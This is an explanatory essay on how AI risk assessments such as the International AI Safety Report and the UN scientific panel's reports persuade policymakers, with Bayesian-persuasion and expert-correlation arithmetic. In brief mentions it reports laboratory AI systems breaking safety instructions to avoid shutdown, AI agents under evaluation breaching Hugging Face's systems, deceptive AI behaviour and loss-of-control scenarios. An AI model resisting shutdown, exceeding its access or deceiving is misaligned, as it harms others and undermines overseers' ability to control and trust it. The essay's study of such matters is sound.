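# How scientific assessments of AI risk persuade, and what that does to their reliability

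## The reports, their authors and their readers

A scientific assessment of AI risk is a report for policymakers in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Governments began commissioning such reports in 2023. The best known are the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit in Britain that year, and the publications of a 40-member scientific panel that the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. National agencies have started to issue their own reports. The usual point of comparison is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988.

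An assessment has an effect only if somebody believes it. Most ministers and officials cannot check the studies behind a claim, so they judge it by who wrote the report, how many experts agree, how confident the wording is, and what comes first in the summary. These signs often reflect the strength of the evidence, but authors and sponsors can also use them to make a claim look firmer than it is, and readers who cannot check the studies will have trouble telling the difference. The way a report is produced therefore matters a good deal, especially who picks the authors and who can still change the wording on the last day.

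### What makes a report an assessment

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly resolution that set up the UN panel, gives it the task of issuing "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research". The panel's assessors therefore run no new experiments. They read what other people have found, decide how much to trust it, and say what it shows as a whole.

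An assessment summarises existing research, whereas primary research, such as a clinical trial, collects new data. An assessment is closer to a systematic review, which also summarises other people's work. But a systematic review follows a protocol, fixed in advance, that specifies which databases to search, which search terms to use and which studies to admit. A second team using the same protocol should end up with nearly the same papers. An assessment usually has no such protocol, and its authors choose studies by expert judgement. This lets them take on questions that a protocol handles badly, where the studies are few, very different from one another or only weeks old, but it also means an outsider cannot rerun the selection to check whether it was fair.

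In a company's safety report, staff describe tests of their employer's own product, and the employer decides what to publish. An open letter need not present evidence, because its signatories are endorsing a demand. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Thousands of people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who now chairs one of the two big AI assessments and co-chairs the other. By signing, he publicly stated what he wanted AI companies to do, but an assessment he chairs should report what the research shows without making such demands.

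Assessments draw on all these other kinds of document. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued a preliminary report with 386 references. They include a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening, a systematic review of AI tutoring systems in schools, and Anthropic's technical report on its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Each appears in the text only as a number in square brackets, so readers have to trust the authors to have given them different weights.

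### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments asked for a common evidence base on advanced AI. Britain commissioned the work and houses its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The deadlines followed the diplomatic schedule. An interim report came out in May 2024, just before the second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, before the summit in India.

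A year between full reports is a long gap in this field, so the team published two shorter "key updates" in late 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio said the aim was to keep decision-makers informed ahead of the next full report, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

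The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. General-purpose systems can perform a wide variety of tasks; the large language models behind chatbots are one example. For 2026, the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did this partly to complement the new UN panel, which has a broader scope. The omission of these subjects is not a finding that the problems have shrunk.

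The opening pages name 34 people as chair or writers. Under Bengio come two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, then three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most of them work at universities, think tanks or non-profit research groups, and none gives an affiliation with a company that builds frontier models. External specialists read the early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to three further sets of readers:

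- an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated (the published list includes China and India but not the United States);
- 24 senior advisers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues for treating AI as a normal technology;
- civil society groups and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which thereby comment on a text about their own products.

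None of these readers can block a sentence. The advisory panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers take up comments "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues say that the writing team had full discretion over the content and that the Chair bears ultimate responsibility. This arrangement is fast and denies governments and companies a veto, but it also makes the judgement of one small team, and of the Chair in particular, matter more than the long list of contributors might suggest.

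In the press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report described the report as "authored by" more than 100 independent experts. According to the report itself, a team of just over 30 wrote it, with guidance from more than 100. An adviser is counted in the larger number even if the writers rejected their objection.

### The UN panel

The idea for a UN body came from an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Its final report, in 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a global forum on AI governance. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, an open call in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, Guterres recommended 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Inquirer,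 a Philippine newspaper, reported that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates and that the Trump administration complained that the selection lacked transparency.

Under the resolution, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and every member must disclose conflicts of interest, at nomination and afterwards. Members serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

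The resolution, which excludes military uses of AI, calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which should inform decisions without recommending them, and for thematic briefs as the Panel sees fit. The Panel presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the Assembly created alongside it. The first Dialogue was held on 6 and 7 July 2026, about four months after the Panel first met. The Panel did the work in roughly three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It released the result on 1 July and called it a preliminary report. In its press release that day, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised the first comprehensive report for 2027. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May of that year.

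The Panel alone decides the content of its reports. The UN neither reviews nor approves its findings, and the three people from United Nations University who helped with drafting took their instructions on substance from the Panel. Its members support the text by "broad consensus". The preliminary report had no outside check before publication. In describing the process, the Panel mentions its own meetings and places wider consultation with external experts after the report. The report is therefore preliminary in substance as well as in name, and represents what 40 well-qualified people could agree on in one spring.

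The founding resolution also contains almost nothing on procedure. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that this is because governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and settled for a vague text. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore write and then apply the rules for selecting evidence, reviewing drafts and settling disagreements. Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, thinks this gives them unusual freedom but is also a lot to ask of people who mostly meet online.

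According to Oweke, thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release issued by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 21 September, presents the first brief, which analyzes an incident from that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. The briefs are meant to come out quickly, but this means the Panel's least scrutinized work can reach the most powerful readers when they are paying attention.

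The UN Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* have different sponsors but share people and ideas. Bengio leads or co-leads both, and two of the Panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: if they act early, they must rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for better evidence, they may act too late. The Panel's chapter on governance cites the *International AI Safety Report* as its source for this idea. Agreement between the two reports is still evidence, but it is weaker than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

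### A national example

Some governments produce their own reports. The British government published the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. The report brings together two years of the institute's tests on leading AI models. According to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023 and, before the report, had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies.

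The trends report is a borderline case. It has the same readers as an assessment and offers the same kind of overview, but it is closer to primary research because the evidence is the institute's own. This lets the institute report on matters such as cyber security, or AI help with biology and chemistry, from tests it ran itself. But an outside reader has to rely on a single organisation for both the data and the interpretation. In the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the British government is open about wanting to change minds. It says the report should "cut through hype and misinformation" and give an "authoritative picture".

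### Who reads them

All these reports name policymakers as their readers, many of whom are poorly equipped to challenge them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. One purpose of the UN reports is to give every member state the same information at the same time. A ministry without a testing laboratory is better off with such a report than relying on company announcements, but it will pass on any errors in the report uncorrected.

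Few readers will finish the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, whose main text runs to some 130 pages. Its executive summary is three pages long. Around the time it released its *Preliminary Report*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered the executive summary on its web page in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. Officials who read Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish but neither English nor French could read only the summary.

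### The IPCC

The IPCC works much more slowly, taking six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and involves governments far more. Its three working groups cover, respectively, the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how societies can adapt, and ways of limiting it. Each group writes its own volume, and a synthesis report closes the cycle. The authors are unpaid volunteers who assess published research and send successive drafts to experts and governments for comment. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 review comments.

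Governments help to define the questions at the start and later review the drafts. Their plenary, in which every member state has a seat, sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. At the end, governments and authors go through the summary for policymakers together and agree on every sentence, a procedure known as line-by-line approval. The experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence and for the scientific conclusions. In Oweke's view, the long cycle makes such extensive review possible, though approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

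AI assessors could not follow that timetable. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held for six years, the length would double between ten and eighteen times, growing at least a thousandfold, and a report planned at the start of the cycle would describe systems that nobody still used. Timely reports on AI therefore have to give up some review, but assessors can choose how much. The *International AI Safety Report* took about a year from planning to publication and had outside readers review its drafts, while the UN panel took three months and postponed wider consultation.

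| | International AI Safety Report (2026 edition) | UN panel (preliminary report, 2026) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit; commission from the UK | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Member governments, through the plenary |
| **Authors** | Chair and 33 writers | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints | Hundreds of volunteer scientists in three working groups |
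| **Time taken** | About a year | About three months | Six to seven years per cycle |
| **Outside review** | Specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | No outside review described; wider consultation to follow publication | Successive drafts open to experts and governments |
| **Who approves the text** | The writing team, with ultimate responsibility on the Chair | The Panel's own members, by broad consensus | Governments and authors together, line by line, for the summary; the authors answer for the scientific conclusions |

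## When persuading a reader makes a report less reliable

### Evidence, presentation and advocacy

Persuading readers means changing what they believe or do, whether by evidence or by how a writer selects and presents it. An assessment is reliable to the extent that its statements are accurate and match the strength of the evidence, and that it leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion. A report can therefore be both persuasive and reliable.

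Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A minister who takes AI more seriously after reading that is responding to evidence. In the next sentence, they added that performance was still "jagged", with leading systems failing at some seemingly simple tasks. If they had cut that sentence or moved it to page 90, the report would still have been true, but the minister would have formed a different impression of what AI agents can do. That would have been persuasion by selection and presentation. If they had gone on to demand that governments license the training of large models, they would have been advocating a policy.

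Every author has to select and order evidence, so selection alone isn't a sign that a report is unreliable. A rough test is whether someone who read only the report would end up believing about the same things as someone who worked through all the evidence. If not, the report has persuaded its reader partly through its presentation, rather than just saving them time.

Advocating a course of action is different from slanting the evidence, and a report can do either without the other. Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, urged colleagues to tell their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, whereas "what to do" is a value choice. Science and value choices overlap a little in practice, because deciding how much proof a claim needs is partly a value judgement (philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk).

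### What gives an assessment influence

Plenty of sound research never reaches a decision. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, looked at why, using cases from American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that scientific information influences decisions only if the people making them see it as:

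- salient, meaning relevant to a choice they face and available in time for it;
- credible, meaning scientifically plausible and technically adequate, from a source they trust;
- legitimate, meaning that the process was fair and took account of the values and concerns of those affected.

A report that falls below the threshold for any one condition is likely to fail, even if it does well on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience because its main audience, the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The IPCC had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected to the lack of scientists and perspectives from those countries. The companion paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts to put science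 to use are more likely to work when they raise all three conditions together.

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all perceptions, and they differ from one audience to the next. Readers who cannot evaluate the science judge credibility by proxy, and they find information more credible once other people do. Credibility is therefore different from reliability. When the UN Panel released its preliminary report, António Guterres described it as "independent science, drawn from every region, and available to every government", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He was claiming credibility with "independent" and legitimacy with "every region", and the Panel had made the report salient by publishing it days before the Global Dialogue. A report with serious errors could have had all these qualities.

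Some steps that make a report more influential also make it more accurate. For instance, inviting experts from more countries can bring in evidence that the original group missed. Other steps involve a trade-off. Cash and colleagues point out that consulting decision makers about which questions a report should address makes it more relevant to them but can make outsiders suspect political interference. Keeping decision makers out protects the report's credibility, but the experts may then answer questions that nobody in government is asking.

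### Advocates and honest brokers

Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four idealised roles from which an expert has to choose. The pure scientist stays out of policy altogether, and the science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions. The issue advocate tries to narrow the range of choices, often to a single preferred one, and the honest broker tries to clarify or widen it. In a later online series with the same title, Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites, which show customers where they could go and leave the choice to them. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an article from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), gives the example of an issue advocate in James Hansen, a climate scientist who argues that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy.

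Pielke regards advocacy as a noble part of democracy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present themselves as neutral scientists while using their authority to push a policy. Readers can discount what an open advocate says, but they have no reason to discount someone who appears neutral. Pielke thinks committees make better brokers than individuals, whose biases nobody corrects, but he also sees authoritative advisory bodies becoming advocates. He has accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology.

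By this classification, the *International AI Safety Report* does the work of an arbiter when it assesses what AI systems can do, and that of a broker when it describes the available safeguards. It makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio, however, acted openly as an advocate when he signed the 2023 pause letter. Readers may not separate his role as an assessor from his role as an advocate, and the assessment's authority can make the demand for a pause more persuasive.

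### The argument, premise by premise

The case for worrying about persuasive reports runs as follows.

1. Authors want policymakers to use their report.
2. Policymakers are more likely to use a report that sounds united, clear and urgent, whether or not the evidence is.
3. Authors control how united, clear and urgent their report sounds.
4. Authors therefore have a reason to make it sound more united, clear or urgent than the evidence is, and this puts its reliability at risk.

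People who write AI assessments are open about wanting them to be used. In a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio explained that the team had made changes, including more specific scenarios and forecasts, to make it "even more useful and accessible". Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in the same volume that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption". A sponsor with that aim gains more from reassurance than from alarm, so authors may face pressure to reassure readers as well as to alarm them. Even authors who want to be read but don't mind what readers decide have a reason to favor unity and clarity. The temptation to add urgency comes mainly when they also want readers to act.

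It is harder to establish whether policymakers prefer firm reports. Some of the best testimony comes from economics. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) collects cases in which analysts made exact predictions from weak assumptions. When Manski presented early work on reporting ranges in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." A former director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws, told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its official predictions. In 2017 the office predicted that a health-care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range.

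Presenting experts as united is similarly attractive. Cash and colleagues note that credibility is hard to establish where experts disagree, and that people who dislike an assessment's implications will draw attention to the disagreement. As for urgency, Schneider told an interviewer in 1989 that scientists who want media coverage "have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" between being effective and being honest, and ended by saying, "I hope that means being both." Critics have quoted the passage for years, usually without its last line, making a complaint about soundbites look like advice to exaggerate. One critic, Julian Simon, also attributed to Schneider a remark about "stretching the truth" that Schneider never made.

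These are mostly remarks by insiders, and there is evidence on the other side. Manski found little support for the common excuse that the public cannot cope with uncertainty; some people dislike it and others manage well. The IPCC describes uncertainty with notable care, and governments have kept commissioning its reports for decades. Manski is more critical of the wider climate debate, arguing in a Northwestern University release (2026) that both the mainstream and the contrarian camp claim more certainty than the science supports. Experiments point both ways too. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) found that a one-sided text won more support for nuclear power than a balanced one, although readers trusted the one-sided text less. Neither style did better at encouraging Covid vaccination.

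The argument, though, depends more on what authors think readers reward than on what readers actually reward. Hausman's client might have been happy with a range, but an analyst who believes otherwise will supply a single number.

Governments share control over the text of IPCC reports, whereas the two AI reports' writers control theirs almost alone. They choose the scope, the order of the summary and the words, though they cannot make experts agree or make evidence arrive sooner. On its web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI highlights one "central warning", that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, although its report also covers health, education and agriculture.

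Xinhua also quoted Bengio's statement from the launch that, given growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour, science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. This is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the chance of catastrophe were one in two or one in a million, because a guarantee requires a chance of zero. Anyone who takes the statement as an estimate of the odds has misunderstood it.

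Once a text is published, its authors lose some of this control. UN News began its story on the Panel's first thematic brief with a call for new safeguards because the current ones were "unravelling". Global Issues' version, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), gave the finding itself, about the causes of one security breach, three paragraphs later.

The premises are sound enough to show that authors are under pressure, but finding out whether they gave in to it requires comparing a particular report with its evidence.

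### Persuasion without a false statement

Authors can give in to the pressure without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far a sender can steer a perfectly rational reader just by choosing what information to produce. In its example, a prosecutor always wants a conviction and a judge wants to reach the correct verdict. The same numbers apply to a panel of experts and a minister.

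Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain AI risk is severe, and will act if the chance reaches 50 per cent. The panel also starts at 30 per cent, but wants the minister to act whether or not the risk is severe. With no report, the minister does nothing. If the panel always finds out and reports the truth, the minister acts 30 per cent of the time.

The panel gets more action by using a blunter method. Say it sets its standard for issuing a warning loosely enough to catch every severe risk, along with three out of every seven risks that are not severe. Out of 100 such cases, the 30 severe ones produce 30 warnings and the other 70 produce 70 × 3/7 = 30 more. The minister, who knows the standard, works out what a warning means with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information:

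P(severe | warning) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A warning means an even chance, which is just enough for the minister to act. Both sides know this, and the panel has made no false statement about the odds. Yet the minister acts in 60 cases out of 100, twice as often as if the panel had told the full truth.

Three in seven is the highest rate of false alarms the panel can use to persuade the minister. With any more, the probability after a warning would drop below 50 per cent, and the minister would ignore every warning. More generally, if the starting probability is *p* and the minister acts only once it reaches a higher level *t*, the panel can get action at most *p*/*t* of the time. A minister who insisted on 75 per cent would act in at most 40 cases out of 100, and one willing to act at the starting probability of 30 per cent would need no persuading.

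| What the panel does | Cases in which the minister acts (of 100) | Severe risks acted on (of 30) | Needless actions | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues no report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Warns only of severe risks | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Warns of all severe risks and 3 in 7 others | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Always warns, and the minister believes it | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

The last column counts a needless action and a missed risk as equally bad, as a threshold of 50 per cent implies. On that count, the three-in-seven standard leaves the minister no better off than no report at all. The minister now catches every severe risk but also makes 30 needless interventions, and only the panel benefits.

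The panel's warnings only partly meet the definition of reliability. They give accurate odds and match the strength of the evidence the panel gathered, but they don't identify the half that readers could ignore, as a more precise method would have done.

A sender who wants to reassure can use the same arithmetic. Suppose the minister's threshold for acting is a 20 per cent chance of a severe risk, so the minister would act without any report. A sender who prefers inaction can give the all-clear for all 70 harmless cases and for 17.5 of the 30 severe ones. The chance of a severe risk after an all-clear is then 17.5/87.5, or 20 per cent. If a minister on the borderline follows the sender's preference, more than half of the severe risks pass without action.

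The result depends on the minister knowing the panel's standard and on the panel having to stick to it, whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow give medical trials as a case where this roughly holds, since researchers must register the design before they enrol any patients. A systematic review's fixed protocol imposes a similar constraint, but most assessments lack one. If the panel is free to warn whenever it likes, and the minister knows both this and what the panel wants, a warning carries no information and the minister's estimate stays at 30 per cent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who cannot commit to a rule never gains more than one who can, provided the reader is rational, so the panel in the example can do no better than 60 cases in 100. The proof also gives authors a selfish reason to commit to rules, because readers who know the rules have grounds to believe the result.

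*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* deals with senders who are only partly bound. In its example, a firm must decide how much to invest after reading a central bank's report, without knowing whether a political leader dictated it. The minister could face the same problem with a panel that, left alone, would warn only of severe risks. If the minister sees more than a three-in-seven chance that somebody ordered the warning regardless of the facts, the probability of a severe risk stays below 50 per cent and the warning does not change the minister's decision. An honest panel can therefore lose its influence if it looks dependent on its sponsor.

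Naive readers change the result far more. A minister who takes every warning to mean that the risk is severe will act each time, so the panel has no reason to keep to the three-in-seven standard. It could warn in all 100 cases and get action in all of them, 70 times needlessly. Even under the three-in-seven standard, such a minister would put the probability of severe risk at 100 per cent when it should be 50, and might agree to measures, such as banning a technology outright, that only near-certainty would justify. Real policymakers probably fall in between, because they know that experts sometimes overstate risks but not how often.

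### Objections

A report may persuade because it is right. If the evidence for a risk is strong and the experts agree, even a plain account will sound united and urgent. A report's persuasiveness is therefore no reason to distrust it, though it is also only weak evidence that the report is right. In the example, half of the panel's warnings were justified, but the minister could not tell which half.

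Unclear reports also mislead, which people who criticise assessments for being too polished tend to forget. An official who finds a hedge in every sentence may conclude that nobody knows anything, or pick out whichever passages suit the policy already being pursued. Governments can also use a muddled report as an excuse to put off a decision.

A report can be clear without claiming certainty, however. Manski suggests that the Congressional Budget Office publish a low and a high figure for each bill, for example with a one-in-ten chance that the real effect is below the low figure and the same chance that it is above the high one. Two figures are almost as easy to read as one. Manski accepts that a single figure makes deciding easier, but the decision may well be worse if the figure is not credible.

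The strongest objection is that exaggeration damages scientists' reputations. Once a prediction's date arrives, users can check whether the scientists were right, and Cash and colleagues observe that the scientists' credibility rises or falls accordingly. Scientists who have spent decades building a reputation have a lot to lose by exaggerating.

This works well for claims that somebody can check soon, such as a panel's prediction that AI systems will manage week-long programming projects by a certain date. It works less well for warnings of catastrophe. If governments respond to a warning and nothing happens, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether the warning was needless or it worked. It is also hard to imagine any event that would disprove the statement that science "cannot guarantee" safety.

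Even when outcomes are visible, a short record shows little about how reliable warnings are. Under the three-in-seven standard, half of all warnings are false alarms, yet three warnings in a row would all be justified one time in eight. Members of the UN Panel serve for three years, long enough for about three annual reports, and may have left before anyone can tell whether their most serious warnings were right.

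## What a claim of consensus says

Ministers who cannot check the studies behind a report often fall back on asking whether the experts agree. "Consensus" is the usual word for a yes, but it covers several situations, and some are much easier to reach than others. Suppose 40 experts have written a report containing 100 findings. A claim of consensus could mean:

- unanimity, where all 40 accept the finding in question;
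- broad agreement with the text, where each expert accepts most of the 100 findings, though not necessarily the same ones;
- absence of objection, where nobody opposed the text strongly enough to stop it;
- agreement in the literature, where most published studies of a question reach the same answer, whatever the 40 authors think;
- convergence, where studies with different methods and different data reach the same answer, so that a single mistake cannot explain them all.

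By "consensus", diplomats usually mean that nobody objects. When the General Assembly created the UN panel "by consensus", it held no vote, and the decision could pass even if some governments had doubts, as long as none objected. Scientists tend to use the word for something more demanding. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. Scientists write assessment reports for governments, so readers may take the word in either sense.

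Broad agreement with a whole report doesn't show that most of the experts accept each finding. If each of 40 experts rejects five of a report's 100 findings, everybody agrees with 95 per cent of it. But those 200 rejections could be concentrated on a few findings, enough for nine of them to be rejected by 21 experts each. Somebody would probably notice and delete those nine, but a finding that a dozen experts reject could easily survive, and readers wouldn't know which one it was.

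### What the authors of the AI reports have signed up to

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims only that its members broadly agree with its text. According to the disclaimer in its preliminary report, no member has to endorse every point, and the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". ("Unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".) The disclaimer does not give the number of members who disagreed or the points they disagreed with. For example, the Panel found that AI systems in laboratories have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but a minister who wants to rely on this finding can't tell from the disclaimer whether all 40 members accept it.

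The *International AI Safety Report* claims less. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) stated that the text did not represent the views of the Chair, any particular writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The 2026 edition (Bengio et al., 2026) softened this to "does not necessarily represent". In both editions the Chair is ultimately responsible for the text, though it need not match the Chair's own opinions. Someone who chairs an assessment ought to report what the research shows even when they read it differently. The disclaimer also means that being on the long list of contributors does not imply agreement with the report.

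The 2025 edition says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A year later, the wording was "contributors differ on some points". In that sentence, the only belief Bengio and colleagues attribute to all contributors is that the world needs constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI.

Other people have described these reports in stronger terms than the reports themselves use. Foxxe Labs, in a blog post aimed partly at Irish AI developers, called the 2026 edition "The First Global Scientific Consensus on AI Risks". Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) credits the Panel's members with reaching "a high degree of scientific consensus" on several core issues in a very short time.

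Officials had encouraged this reading by describing consensus as their aim, and some readers assumed the report had achieved it. An early announcement, *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*, presented the report's advisory panel as a way to build "a broad consensus". In their foreword to the 2025 edition, the British and French ministers acknowledged that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading, and in the next sentence promised to continue the effort "to drive global scientific consensus".

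Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who was in the writing group for both full editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, considers it the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy. The report can identify existing agreement, but creating agreement is a separate job. In Bommasani's view, no established body was doing that job for AI policy when the paper was written, before the UN panel existed.

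### When agreement is a reason to believe

People may agree because they have all seen good evidence, or because they trained in the same departments, worry about the same critics or want the same law. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) that outsiders should treat a consensus as a sign of knowledge only if knowledge explains it better than the alternatives do. He sets three conditions. The experts must mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions, since otherwise they may agree only in words. Their evidence must come from a variety of methods. They must also be socially diverse, for instance in their politics and in whether they work for companies or public bodies, so that a shared bias is an unlikely explanation.

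The AI reports do reasonably well on diversity, at least by nationality. The UN Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. But nationality is an imperfect guide to diversity of thought, because a computer scientist in Chile and one in Finland may have read the same papers, used the same benchmarks and learned from the same textbook.

The variety of evidence depends on the risk. Bengio and colleagues write that some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support, while evidence for risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Agreement that criminals use AI for fraud therefore has a firmer basis than agreement about what systems might do in 2030 would have, even if the same people signed both statements.

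Readers are most likely to overlook the condition of shared meaning. The 2025 edition has a section on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Bengio notes there that researchers still define the relevant capabilities differently and disagree about how to interpret the evidence for some of them. Even the same phrase can mean different things in different documents. In the *International AI Safety Report*, "systemic risks" come from the widespread use of AI across society, such as effects on jobs, while in the European Union's AI Act they are dangers from the most capable models. A European official and one of the report's writers could therefore agree that systemic risks deserve attention while thinking of different things.

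Experts can also decide, for understandable reasons, to look more united than they are. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), John Beatty, a philosopher and historian of biology, examined a 1950s panel of American geneticists that had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation for the public. The question was technically hard and politically charged, and the panel had to choose between reaching a common position and reporting accurately how far its members disagreed. Concern for their credibility and authority as experts influenced that choice. Beatty argues that a group can jointly accept a position, meaning its members will stand behind it in public, even if not all of them believe it.

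Joint acceptance isn't dishonest in itself. Cabinets and juries work in much the same way, and a panel that waited for every member to believe every sentence would publish very little. But readers are misled if they count 40 signatures as 40 separate judgements. The UN Panel partly guards against this by acknowledging in a disclaimer that its members disagree, but readers still don't know on which points.

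### How many opinions 40 experts provide

Even when every signatory sincerely believes a finding, their agreement may be weaker evidence than their number suggests, because experts who rely on the same studies tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of *n* experts estimates some quantity, such as the percentage chance that a certain risk will materialise within ten years. Each estimate contains an error with variance σ² (variance is a measure of how widely errors scatter). Part of the error is common to all the experts, perhaps because they all trust the same flawed study, and the rest is each expert's own. Let *r* be the common part's share of the variance, which is also the correlation between any two experts' errors. Averaging the estimates shrinks the individual part, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but leaves the common part untouched:

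variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

If the experts were fully independent, an average of *m* estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the actual group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation (r) of 0.2, 40 experts count as 40/8.8, or about 4.5 independent ones. A hundred experts count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8. The figure stays below 1/r, which is 5 here, however many experts are added.

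| Correlation between experts' errors | 40 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Limit for any number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

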